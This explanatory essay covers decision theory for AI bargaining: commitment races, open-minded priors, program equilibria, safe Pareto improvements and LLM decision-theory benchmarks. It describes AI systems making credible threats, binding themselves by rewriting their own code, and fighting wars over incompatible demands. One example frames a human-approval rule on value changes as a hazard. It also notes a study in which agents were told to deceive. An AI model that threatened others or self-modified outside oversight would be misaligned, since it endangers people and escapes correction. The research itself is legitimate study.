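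So far Alice has not expected her hypotheses to fail, but many real agents do. Karni and Vierø mention a model by the economist Asen Kochov of a decision maker who knows that his picture of the world may be incomplete. The decision maker's beliefs are a set of priors, which he updates as his picture becomes more precise. If x ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 across Alice's set of priors, always daring would be worth between −0.2 and −3. She would swerve if she judged each policy by its worst value, but she would dare if she used a single prior from the lower end of the set. De Canson notes that Steele and Stefánsson, in their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, consider a "subjective catch-all" for agents that expect to become aware of more.

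An agent like this can do some planning before it discovers new hypotheses. Suppose Alice gives 25% to types she hasn't thought of, and guesses that half of them would dare whatever she did and the other half would always swerve. Always daring then has an expected value of −10 × 0.125 = −1.25. If she instead swerves at a dare, she loses 1 against the normal type and against the half that always dare, for an expected value of −(0.75 + 0.125) = −0.875. She should therefore plan to swerve at a dare, even though she hasn't yet thought of any unusual predictors. If she gives those types 15% instead, the values are −0.75 for always daring and −0.925 for swerving at a dare, so she should plan to dare.

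However, the calculation partly undermines its own premise, because Alice has already thought of the crazy predictor in outline when she asks how often an unknown type would dare regardless. This supports de Canson's view that there is no sharp line between a catch-all and an ordinary hypothesis. It also means the method works only for surprises whose effects she can describe in advance.

Some recent work on agents with faulty models leaves out this kind of suspicion. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that is unsure which causes lead to which effects and sometimes sees something that none of its models can explain. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras and finds that people have started breeding them. The agent has fallback beliefs for when its first set fails, but it doesn't expect to need them. With such beliefs,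 Alice would know what to think after an inexplicable dare. She couldn't get x from them, though, because she would give the crazy type a probability of zero until the dare happened. If she planned using that zero, she would always dare.

Halpern and colleagues also show how a false model can survive indefinitely. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise and, because it never skips a day, never learns that the sun would rise anyway. Alice can be in a similar position, because as long as she always dares and meets only normal predictors, they all swerve and she sees no evidence that her list of types is too short.

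### Newly discovered principles for setting priors

An agent may also discover that it has been choosing its priors badly. Macé and colleagues expect that early AI systems might have arbitrary priors, or priors based on principles the systems would reject on reflection. They think such systems should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments when they find better principles. They consider this especially important for priors over logical facts, although they aren't sure good principles for those exist.

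Suppose Alice uses the principle of indifference to set x at 1/2. She then encounters the objection that indifference depends on how one counts the possibilities, and switches to a principle based on how predictors evolve, which gives 1/20. She hasn't thought of any new type of predictor, but her best policy has changed from swerving to daring. An agent that revised its prior only for new hypotheses would have to keep following a principle it had rejected.

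Allowing such revisions makes it even harder to keep the evidence from influencing x. Once Alice has seen a dare, she can save herself 9 by swerving, and she may do so under any principle that puts x above 1/10. If she starts to doubt her principles then, she has a motive to find one that lets her swerve. She could guard against this by accepting only principles that she would also have accepted before the game, but she would have to judge that after seeing the dare.

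## Whether rivals can exploit an open-minded agent: threats and commitment races

Alice thinks of crazy predictors because she sees a predictor dare. A rival that understands this can choose its actions partly for the ideas they will give her. Macé and colleagues accept that a normal predictor can benefit from an open-minded agent in this way, but they think a better prior is worth it. The critics worry that if rivals can gain by startling an open-minded agent, they will compete to do it first.

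### Why agents race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent ignores how its options arose, so it gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, even if the other side created the threat to make it give in. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve to avoid a crash.

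Here, an agent commits "first" if its rival learns of the commitment, or works it out, before making its own. Until then, the commitment can't influence the rival. If one driver throws out his steering wheel on Monday and the other throws out hers on Tuesday without having heard about his, his commitment doesn't affect her and they crash. An agent can therefore protect itself from a rival's commitment by committing before it has thought much about the rival.

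Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a large number of commitments at once. An agent that does this early bases them all on what it believes at the time. It would choose better commitments if it first thought longer about game theory and how other agents reason. But other agents may be predicting its thoughts, and the longer it thinks, the more likely it is to discover another agent's commitment and give in to it. Macé and colleagues worry that this pressure to commit early could lead early AI systems to become updateless while important hypotheses are still missing from their priors.

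In Kokotajlo's example of how a commitment race could end badly, two AI systems each decide early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet and go to war.

Two AI systems can make incompatible commitments even if each demands only what a respectable theory of fairness would give it, as the earlier example of puppies and rainbows shows. With 60 units of water and land for only 30 puppies, Nash's solution gave 30 of each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave 40 rainbows and 20 puppies. If a rainbow-making system has committed to fight for 40 rainbows and a puppy-making one for 30 puppies, they need 70 units of water, 10 more than there are.

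One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make the threat credible. An AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its own code. Reputation also discourages people from giving in to threats, since giving in to a bully today invites more bullying tomorrow, but it may matter less to an AI system that expects few rivals or a single decisive dispute.

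These are reasons to think that commitment races could happen, but Kokotajlo isn't certain that they are a big problem. In the essay, Kokotajlo recalls first hearing of updatelessness, resolving to be updateless from then on, and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

### The dispute over open-mindedness

In a comment on the proposal, Kokotajlo argued that open-mindedness only moves the commitment race elsewhere, even though an agent that can revise its prior need not stay bound by what it believed when it knew little. Open-minded agents don't treat a rival's action as evidence, but an action that nobody had imagined still makes them add a hypothesis to their priors, perhaps with substantial probability. A rival could therefore commit to something outrageous, such as crashing into anyone who doesn't both swerve and then pay a toll, and make sure that Alice hears of it. She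 revises her prior and may find that the policy she should have had all along is to pay. Every agent that foresees this has a reason to make outrageous commitments too, and to make them early.

Clifton, one of the proposal's three authors, didn't see why this was objectionable, since normal predictors would profit just as much if Alice had known about crazy types from the beginning and swerved because she thought them likely enough.

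Kokotajlo asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitation. Suppose someone learns that you give in to threats and threatens you, and you give in and wish you had never been born. You too would have wanted to give in if you had known from the beginning that the threat was coming. Clifton answered that the relevant question is what you would have wanted if you had known that such a threat might come. Anyone who objects to Alice ever swerving must also object when she has known about crazy types all along, and must want her to dare even if nearly every rival is crazy.

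This seems a good answer to the charge that open-mindedness creates a new weakness, provided Alice's revised prior is the one she should have had. Clifton added that the rule gives rivals an incentive to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know from the start. That is less convincing, because a rival can choose which of these things to mention. Suppose Alice knows of ten types of normal predictor and treats all types she knows of as equally likely. When she learns of one crazy type, she gives it a probability of 1/11 and dares. If a rival then points out that a predictor might also dare because of a sensor fault, the types that dare regardless have a combined probability of 2/12, and she swerves. She would have wanted to know about both, but she would also have wanted to know about the types that always swerve, which the rival had no reason to mention.

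Dagon objects that a commitment is worth less if the agent can revoke it. This objection concerns what happens before any revision. Dagon thinks that if Alice suspects her model is incomplete, she should include that suspicion in her present probabilities and then choose once. The proposers agreed that a catch-all hypothesis could prevent some bad commitments, but replied that it doesn't settle what Alice should do once she has thought of a specific type.

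In their last comment, Dagon said that the discussion was missing the actual proportion of normal and crazy opponents, and that a "crazy" opponent may just be a normal one who committed first.

### An illustration with stubborn and responsive rivals

A simple illustrative model shows how much depends on that proportion. Suppose a share r of rivals are stubborn and dare regardless of Alice's policy. The rest are responsive, like the normal predictor, and dare only if they foresee that she will yield.

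With the same payoffs as before, she loses 10r on average if she always dares. If she yields, every rival dares and she loses 1 each time.

| Share of stubborn rivals (r) | Average loss if she always dares | Average loss if she yields | Dares per 100 games if she always dares | Dares per 100 games if she yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 30 | 100 |

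Her best policy depends only on whether r is above 1/10. She cannot reliably estimate r from how often her rivals dare, because if she always yields, they dare in every game, whatever r is. If she concluded that nearly all rivals were stubborn, she would keep yielding and lose 100 over a hundred games. If r were 2%, daring in those games would have lost her only about 20.

The model also separates two kinds of outrageous commitment. Suppose a rival binds itself because it foresees that Alice would yield to a commitment. This rival is responsive, although it looks stubborn because it will now crash if she dares. If her policy had been to dare, it would have foreseen that and left itself free. Alice therefore shouldn't count it towards r, and its commitment works only if she does. A rival that bound itself before it had considered her at all is stubborn, even if it is sane.

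A rival can also be stubborn by accident. In an example the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984, a man on a desert island enslaves another by threatening to blow up the island, and he always carries out his threats. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Then the other man briefly forgets this and repeats his threat to get a coconut. The slave ignores it, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. An updateless agent would reject the claim that acting on it was irrational, though it would still have to include forgetful rivals in r.

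When r is above 1/10, Alice yields and responsive rivals profit. With r at 30%, she loses 1 per game by yielding instead of an average of 3 by daring, which supports Clifton's defence. But the model assumes, among other things, that she knows r, so Kokotajlo's worry remains. She can measure r only by refusing to yield. Over fifty games, she would lose about 10 by daring if r were 2%, compared with 50 by yielding, but about 150 by daring if r were 30%. If a crash means a war between AI systems, even one test is too dangerous. She has to estimate r by reasoning about where rivals come from, and every responsive rival would like her to overestimate it.

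The model also treats r as fixed, but r depends on who reasons about whom first. Suppose a rival has the same losses as Alice. If it looks at her policy and finds that she will dare, it has to swerve and loses 1. A rival that instead binds itself to dare without looking loses nothing if Alice examines rivals and yields to those already bound, and loses 10 if she doesn't. Binding itself blindly is better for the rival when it thinks the probability that she will yield is above 9/10.

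So if most agents yield to blind commitments, more rivals will make them, r will rise, and yielding will be the right policy. If most agents stand firm, few rivals will take the risk, and standing firm will be the right policy. Either situation could sustain itself, and the model doesn't determine which one agents will end up in. Alice could also make a blind commitment herself, but if both sides do so, they crash.

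### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

In a February 2024 essay, Soto describes a trade-off in which responding to a rival gives it power over an agent, but never responding leads to conflict with stubborn rivals. Even thinking about a rival can give it this power, so an agent may decide after only a few seconds of thought that it should commit before thinking any further. Soto quotes Demski's description of two updateless agents that meet and begin "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

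Yudkowsky disagreed with this picture of an agent that fears information. He thought a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something. Punishing it should leave that other agent worse off, since otherwise the punishment would be an ordinary strategy.

Soto agreed, and said that the talk of fear had been a caricature. An updateless agent can learn everything, but it has to decide from its prior which facts its actions will depend on. No rule for making this decision is right for every prior. Alice should ignore dares if her prior puts r at 2%, but respond to them if it puts r at 30%. Suppose that two updateless agents meet, and each gives a 2% probability to the other's being stubborn. Each chooses the best policy by its own prior, which is to dare whatever happens, and they crash because both were wrong about the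 other.

Soto argued that even very intelligent agents may not find a way round this, and compared bargaining to the board game Go. As a Go program gets stronger, it beats humans more easily but has no easier a time against a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because more intelligent agents will find better ways to cooperate and also better tricks for getting a larger share. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would easily avoid commitment races. This estimate is a judgement, and the comparison with Go is imperfect, since one player's gain at Go is always the other's loss, whereas both sides in a bargain want to avoid a war.

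Soto had also written that open-mindedness leaves the trade-off in place and only explores which partial commitments look beneficial by our current beliefs. In a later comment, Clifton wrote that if an agent knows of specific and strong enough reasons why staying open-minded would harm it, such as punishment by other agents, then the open-minded rule itself recommends closing its mind. If the agent knows of no such reasons, Clifton argued, assuming that open-mindedness does more harm than good would be arbitrary, and the agent should stay open-minded.

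This makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't reassure anyone who worries about commitment races. Kokotajlo's essay arguably supplies a specific reason, so an agent that has thought of them is already in the first situation. It must then weigh the chance that a rival will manipulate its awareness against the chance that it is missing something important, using the same immature prior that made open-mindedness attractive.

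### Yielding only some of the time

Alice has so far yielded either to every dare or to none. Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, proposed a policy in between. Suppose two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. He would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Either demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6 = 5/9 × $9 = $5), so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early they committed to it.

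The same idea helps Alice. Suppose again that rivals have the same losses as she does, and that they can foresee the probability with which she dares but not what she will do in a particular game. If she answers a dare by daring just over one time in ten, a responsive rival loses slightly more than 1 on average by daring and exactly 1 by swerving, so it swerves. Against a stubborn rival, she loses about 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so her average loss is about 1.9r. With r at 30%, that is 0.57, compared with 3 for always daring and 1 for always yielding. This policy beats always yielding as long as r is below about 53%.

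Randomising gives her a large margin for error about r, but she has to know how much her rivals dislike crashing. If they lose only 5 in a crash, she must dare more than one time in five to deter them, and her loss against a stubborn rival rises to 2.8. Randomising also can't deter a rival that has already bound itself, so she still loses something against stubborn rivals.

Yudkowsky's method also relies on a standard of fairness. If the other player sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, it will keep demanding $6, and about one time in six both will get nothing, though this is still much better than a war. Another commenter objected that a rival could apply the same method to the standard itself, by punishing Alice for thinking that $5 is fair until she adopts a standard the rival likes better. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would bargain in a way that never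 rewards an opponent for this sort of cleverness. The commenter agreed that an agent could do so, but saw no reason to think that most superintelligences would.

Wei Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in theory. Dai had thought about it on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have and couldn't derive one from first principles.

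Kokotajlo took a position between them. Agents that deserve to be called rational will probably handle commitments well, but the first powerful AI systems may follow textbook theories under which they always make the best response to what others have done. However, threats are worthwhile only if enough agents give in. In the illustration, a rival should bind itself blindly only if it is more than 90% confident that Alice will yield. A moderate number of agents with some built-in resistance to exploitation could therefore make outrageous commitments a losing strategy for everyone. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to manage this at least as well as people do, though Dai pointed out that people are not very good at it.

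### What bargainers would believe about each other

Replying to Kokotajlo's essay, Clifton suggested that an AI system could commit early to a procedure, instead of making a rigid demand or no commitment at all. When it met another agent, the two would agree on a model of the world using whatever they knew by then, and apply a bargaining solution to it. The early commitment would therefore not rely on the system's early beliefs. The agents would still have to agree on which solutions were acceptable, and the puppy-maker and the rainbow-maker disagreed about exactly that. Kokotajlo found the suggestion reasonable but wanted a stronger reason to think it safe, having seen other commitments that looked good turn out to be dangerous.

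*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) includes partial commitments of this kind. Before two agents bargain, each can commit to some limits on how it will bargain, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. Closing a channel works like wearing a blindfold in Chicken, because a rival gains nothing by throwing out its steering wheel if Alice can't see it do so, though the rival can wear a blindfold too. The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that only two agents interact at a time, so it leaves out the effects of reputation.

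In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni asks why such capable agents would end up with incompatible demands. Suppose Alice and Bob are each choosing a program to bargain for them. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can foresee this, and she has a reason to make her program demand more from anyone who read it first, since they are probably willing to adjust. Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demands whenever they conflict with the other side's, but then Alice has a reason to demand more from programs of that kind.

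Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and that a conflict leaves both with nothing. If Bob looks first, Alice's program will demand 70 and he will get 30. If he demands 50 without looking, he thinks there is an 80% chance that she will accept, so he expects to get 40 on average. He therefore doesn't look, and accepts a 20% risk of conflict. An updateless Bob faces the same decision, because he still has to decide whether his policy should depend on what he would see.

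Alice and Bob might also avoid conflict if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice, and which shortcuts they take. Conflict could therefore happen without either agent making an obvious mistake, though none of this makes it inevitable.

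Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. DiGiovanni doubts this prediction is safe here, because it requires each agent to have accurate beliefs about the other's program, and Bob has just found a reason not to acquire them. He could study Alice's past behaviour instead, but a hundred small price negotiations may reveal little about what she will do in a single dispute with enormous stakes, especially if her beliefs about other agents have changed since. He could also ask what he would do in her place, but that works only if she belongs to the same cluster of similar reasoners as he does.

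DiGiovanni therefore recommends asking what each agent would plausibly believe about the other and which action it would then expect to turn out best. By this test, Alice needs more than a wish to avoid exploitation to justify ignoring a new hypothesis. She needs reason to believe that rivals would treat her worse if she took it into account, and by enough to outweigh what she would lose to stubborn rivals by ignoring it. DiGiovanni cites the discussion by Macé and colleagues as an example of how avoiding exploitation can differ from doing what is best on average.

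For similar reasons, DiGiovanni is cautious about the phrase "commitment race", which carries associations that the argument about Alice and Bob doesn't need. If Bob thinks he is racing to move first, he might commit to ignoring all of Alice's offers, including an offer to limit the damage if their demands conflict. Yet accepting that offer might not weaken his demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns in its April 2026 research agenda that credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands. The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

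## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses its player's moves. Game theorists call this a program game or open-source game. Bob's program can find out how Alice's will behave by reading it, so it can act as a predictor without any special powers.

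Alice's program has to return a move for every program Bob might submit, so she chooses a whole policy in advance when she writes it, as UDT 1.1 requires. She has to care even about moves her program will never make, because Bob's program may base its own move on them. An updateful person who writes such a program gets many of the benefits of being updateless, because the program follows the policy for her. But she also has the problem of missing hypotheses, because Bob may submit a kind of program she never imagined.

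### Three programs for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so players who can't see each other's code will normally both defect.

The oldest remedy is a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. Two economists described it in the 1980s, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used it to illustrate program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player can gain by switching to a different one. If Alice submits this program, Bob gets 2 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting anything else. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment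 to one copy makes the two programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy runs.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had programs search for a proof instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots are guaranteed to cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other and mutual defection seems just as consistent. The guarantee comes from Löb's theorem, which caused trouble for agents trying to prove their own reliability. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

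1. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

Both programs therefore find the proof, and each player gets 2. A practical version would search only proofs up to a certain length, which still works if the limit is high enough.

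FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its formal system proves only truths. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Its move therefore depends on what the opponent would do in a hypothetical game, much as Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do in a hypothetical situation.

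A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate without running a simulation with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise copy what the opponent does against it. When two copies meet, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so a chain takes 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

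Suppose that Alice submits this program and that Bob's program cooperates with it with probability q. Alice's program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and Bob's average payoff is

1 + 2(0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 1.1 + 0.9q.

This is highest when q is 1, so Bob does best by cooperating. If he always defects, he gets 1.1 and Alice gets 0.95, slightly less than the 1 she would get by defecting too.

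The table shows Alice's average payoff with each design.

| Bob's program | Alice's cooperates only with exact copies | Alice's looks for a proof (FairBot) | Alice's simulates, with a 5% chance of cooperating outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as Alice's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with a comment added | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |

### Opponents of an unforeseen form

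The exact-copy program can't cooperate with an opponent whose code its author did not foresee. The author could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would still defect against any program not on the list. FairBot and the simulating program instead check whether each opponent cooperates with them. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages or different formal systems. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that a proof-based program and a simulating one can also cooperate with each other.

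If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes. FairBot would then defect, which protects Alice but loses the gains from cooperation. The simulating program only has to run the network, which must finish in a reasonable time and behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. Oesterheld's original method doesn't generally work for three or more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends it to larger games, but shows that simulation can't achieve everything that exact-copy programs can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

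FairBot and the simulating program can handle unfamiliar opponents because their programmers knew in advance which move they wanted an opponent to make. In bargaining, each side wants a different agreement, and being able to read each other's code does not determine who should give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, another is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each user thinks the other's program will probably yield to one that always insists on a particular slot. So both submit programs that always insist on their own favourite, and they never meet, even though each program can read the other.

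### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that each ends up at least as well off as under its original strategy, whatever that strategy would have led to. The parties don't have to agree on who should give way.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both commissions will raise armies, since an unarmed country would risk invasion, and if both then demand the desert, a devastating war will follow. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what they will decide, or even how likely war is.

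Each parliament can still improve on the default by telling its commission to raise no army, to choose only whether the country's leader should demand the desert, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If only one country would have demanded the desert, it still gets it, and if both would have, they have a harmless quarrel instead of a war. Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other parliament giving matching ones, because otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

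The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, that removing such options doesn't affect their choice, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption is demanding, because each commission must fear a harmless quarrel as much as a war. If it only pretended to, it would have less reason to hold back its demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments could pay their commissions according to the modified game. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they apply similar reasoning to someone choosing which game a group of agents will play, again without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach.

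### Renegotiation when both sides demand 60

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider agents that do assign probabilities to what others will do, and ask when each would choose a safe Pareto improvement for its own benefit. In their simplest version, each player adds a renegotiation clause to the program it would otherwise have used, which becomes its default. The resulting program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also has a renegotiation clause. If not, it follows its default.
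2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If both clauses replace that outcome with the same improvement, it carries out its part of the improvement. Otherwise it follows its default.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 units and any deal using all of them gives each side between 40 and 60. A war would destroy the units and do each side further damage worth 50. The table shows what happens if both programs demand 60.

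| What the clauses provide for | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| No clauses, so they fight | −50 | −50 |
| Each takes 40, and 20 go unused | 40 | 40 |
| Each takes 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both kinds of clause are better than war for both sides, as long as the demands stay the same. But if the clauses give each side 50, Bob has a reason to demand 60 and clash with Alice rather than accept 40. If they give each side only 40, he gets 40 either way. Yudkowsky's method of sometimes rejecting unfair demands similarly removes the gain from making them.

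DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. In this example, the guarantee is 40. If an efficient deal could give all 100 units to either side, the guarantee would be 0. That would still prevent the loss of 50, but both sides could end up with nothing.

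The guarantee requires a more elaborate clause. If each program proposed a single improvement, Alice and Bob might propose different ones and still fight. So each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, which may depend on the other program, and the two carry out an efficient outcome from the overlap. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The players know what every outcome is worth to both sides.
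- They choose their programs independently, and the programs can read each other exactly.
- Each player is certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
- A player includes a clause, or a further acceptable outcome, whenever doing so makes no difference to its expected payoff.
- If the programs add outcomes to the overlap that both sides like at least as much as the one already chosen, the final choice is no worse for either side.

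Each player only has to do what is best according to its own beliefs, even if it predicts the other player incorrectly. However, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that each must either treat its own choice of program as negligible evidence about the other's choice or ignore that evidence. An evidential agent bargaining with a near copy of itself would not meet this condition.

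The assumption about punishment is easier to defend for some clauses than for others. DiGiovanni points out that a renegotiation clause can apply only if Bob's program makes the same demands it would have made against Alice's default. If he demands more because she has a clause, the clause does not apply. This makes it safer than a program that lowers its demands whenever there is a conflict.

But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the more elaborate algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the guaranteed minimum unconditionally. Suppose Bob could settle for 50 in the renegotiation or hold out for 60. If failure meant war, he would hold out only if he were more than 10/11 sure that Alice would give in, but if failure gave him 40, he would need to be only more than 1/2 sure. The Center suggests making the offer only if Bob does not exploit it in this way, but has not yet confirmed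 formally that this works.

### Protection for an agent that missed something

A renegotiation clause could help an agent that commits before it has conceived of the other side's principle of fairness, which is the kind of agent Macé and colleagues worried about. Suppose Alice demands 60 under one standard of fairness, and Bob demands 60 under another that she has never heard of. The clause depends only on the outcomes, not on Bob's reasons, so they can still get 40 each instead of fighting. Alice doesn't have to revise her prior or decide how probable she should have considered Bob's standard.

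However, she must include the clause before she commits. If she is certain that every rival will accept 40, the clause adds nothing to her expected payoff under her prior. She will then include it only because the theory assumes that players include clauses that don't change their expected payoff. If the clause lowers that payoff even slightly, she will leave it out. The agents that most need protection from a missing hypothesis may therefore see the least reason to arrange it.

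Bob's program also needs a compatible clause in a form that Alice's program recognises. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can check whether each other's code follows a particular template, so a clause with the same purpose but an unfamiliar form might not count. This is a milder version of the exact-copy program's weakness. The clause can also fail if Alice doesn't understand what Bob values. For example, if he would rather fight than accept a settlement he considers unjust, taking 40 is not an improvement for him. The clause doesn't help against a crazy predictor that never renegotiates.

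An agent that understands these clauses may still refuse them. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three reasons: a counterpart that accepts the clause might bargain harder, one that rejects it might bargain harder against agents that use it, and the two sides might insist on different improvements. Suppose Alice demands 60 and is 95% sure that, without a clause, Bob will accept 40. If they clash, she gets −50, so she expects 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 50 = 54.5. A clause that gives each side 40 after a clash raises this to 59 if Bob's behaviour doesn't change. But if the clause leads him to demand 60 every time, she gets only 40 and would be better off without it.

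Alice could choose to take part only if Bob demands what he would have demanded had she refused. The Center calls this condition participation independence and notes that it might not be enough. Bob might demand 60 whether or not she takes part, but would have demanded only 50 if he had known beforehand that she wouldn't. He is then demanding more because he expects the clause to protect him, much as an insured person may take more risks. Researchers have not settled whether agents should also refuse to take part when this happens.

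Developers could also remove the option by accident. One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent gives its successor so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. In one of the Center's examples, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

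### Tests on language models

In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. In Newcomb's original problem, unlike the transparent version, the agent can't see whether the second box holds the million. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that in the 2024 study, models that did well on the other questions and on tests of general ability were more likely to take only the second box. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now publishes results for a benchmark with 407 questions that have correct answers. Guessing scores 40%, and the benchmark's creators think a perfect score is possible or nearly so. They don't score questions about which theory a model favours, since those have no objectively correct answer.

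The first of these sources also reports tests of models from early 2026, which took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In the smoking problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Functional decision theory recommends both of the models' choices, whereas causal decision theory recommends smoking but taking both boxes. These results don't show that the models follow functional decision theory, because the puzzles are famous and the models may be repeating popular answers.

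Training can also change which theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The copies had the same weights and instructions, so they were effectively equally likely to cooperate. But whatever one copy did, the other scored 1 point more by defecting, so reinforcement learning tends to favour defection. In a test with 1,000 samples, the model was 3.4 times as likely to consider causal decision theory correct after training as before. A developer could therefore change an agent's decision theory unintentionally.

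Language-model agents typically defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that learning how similar they are to their opponents can lead them to cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested models in games where they could see each other's code. They first tested models' understanding of such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments, and 84.2% when they also scrambled nearly all the other names in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

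In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game about collecting coins. Each match had ten stages, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. Before writing a new program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where that would help.

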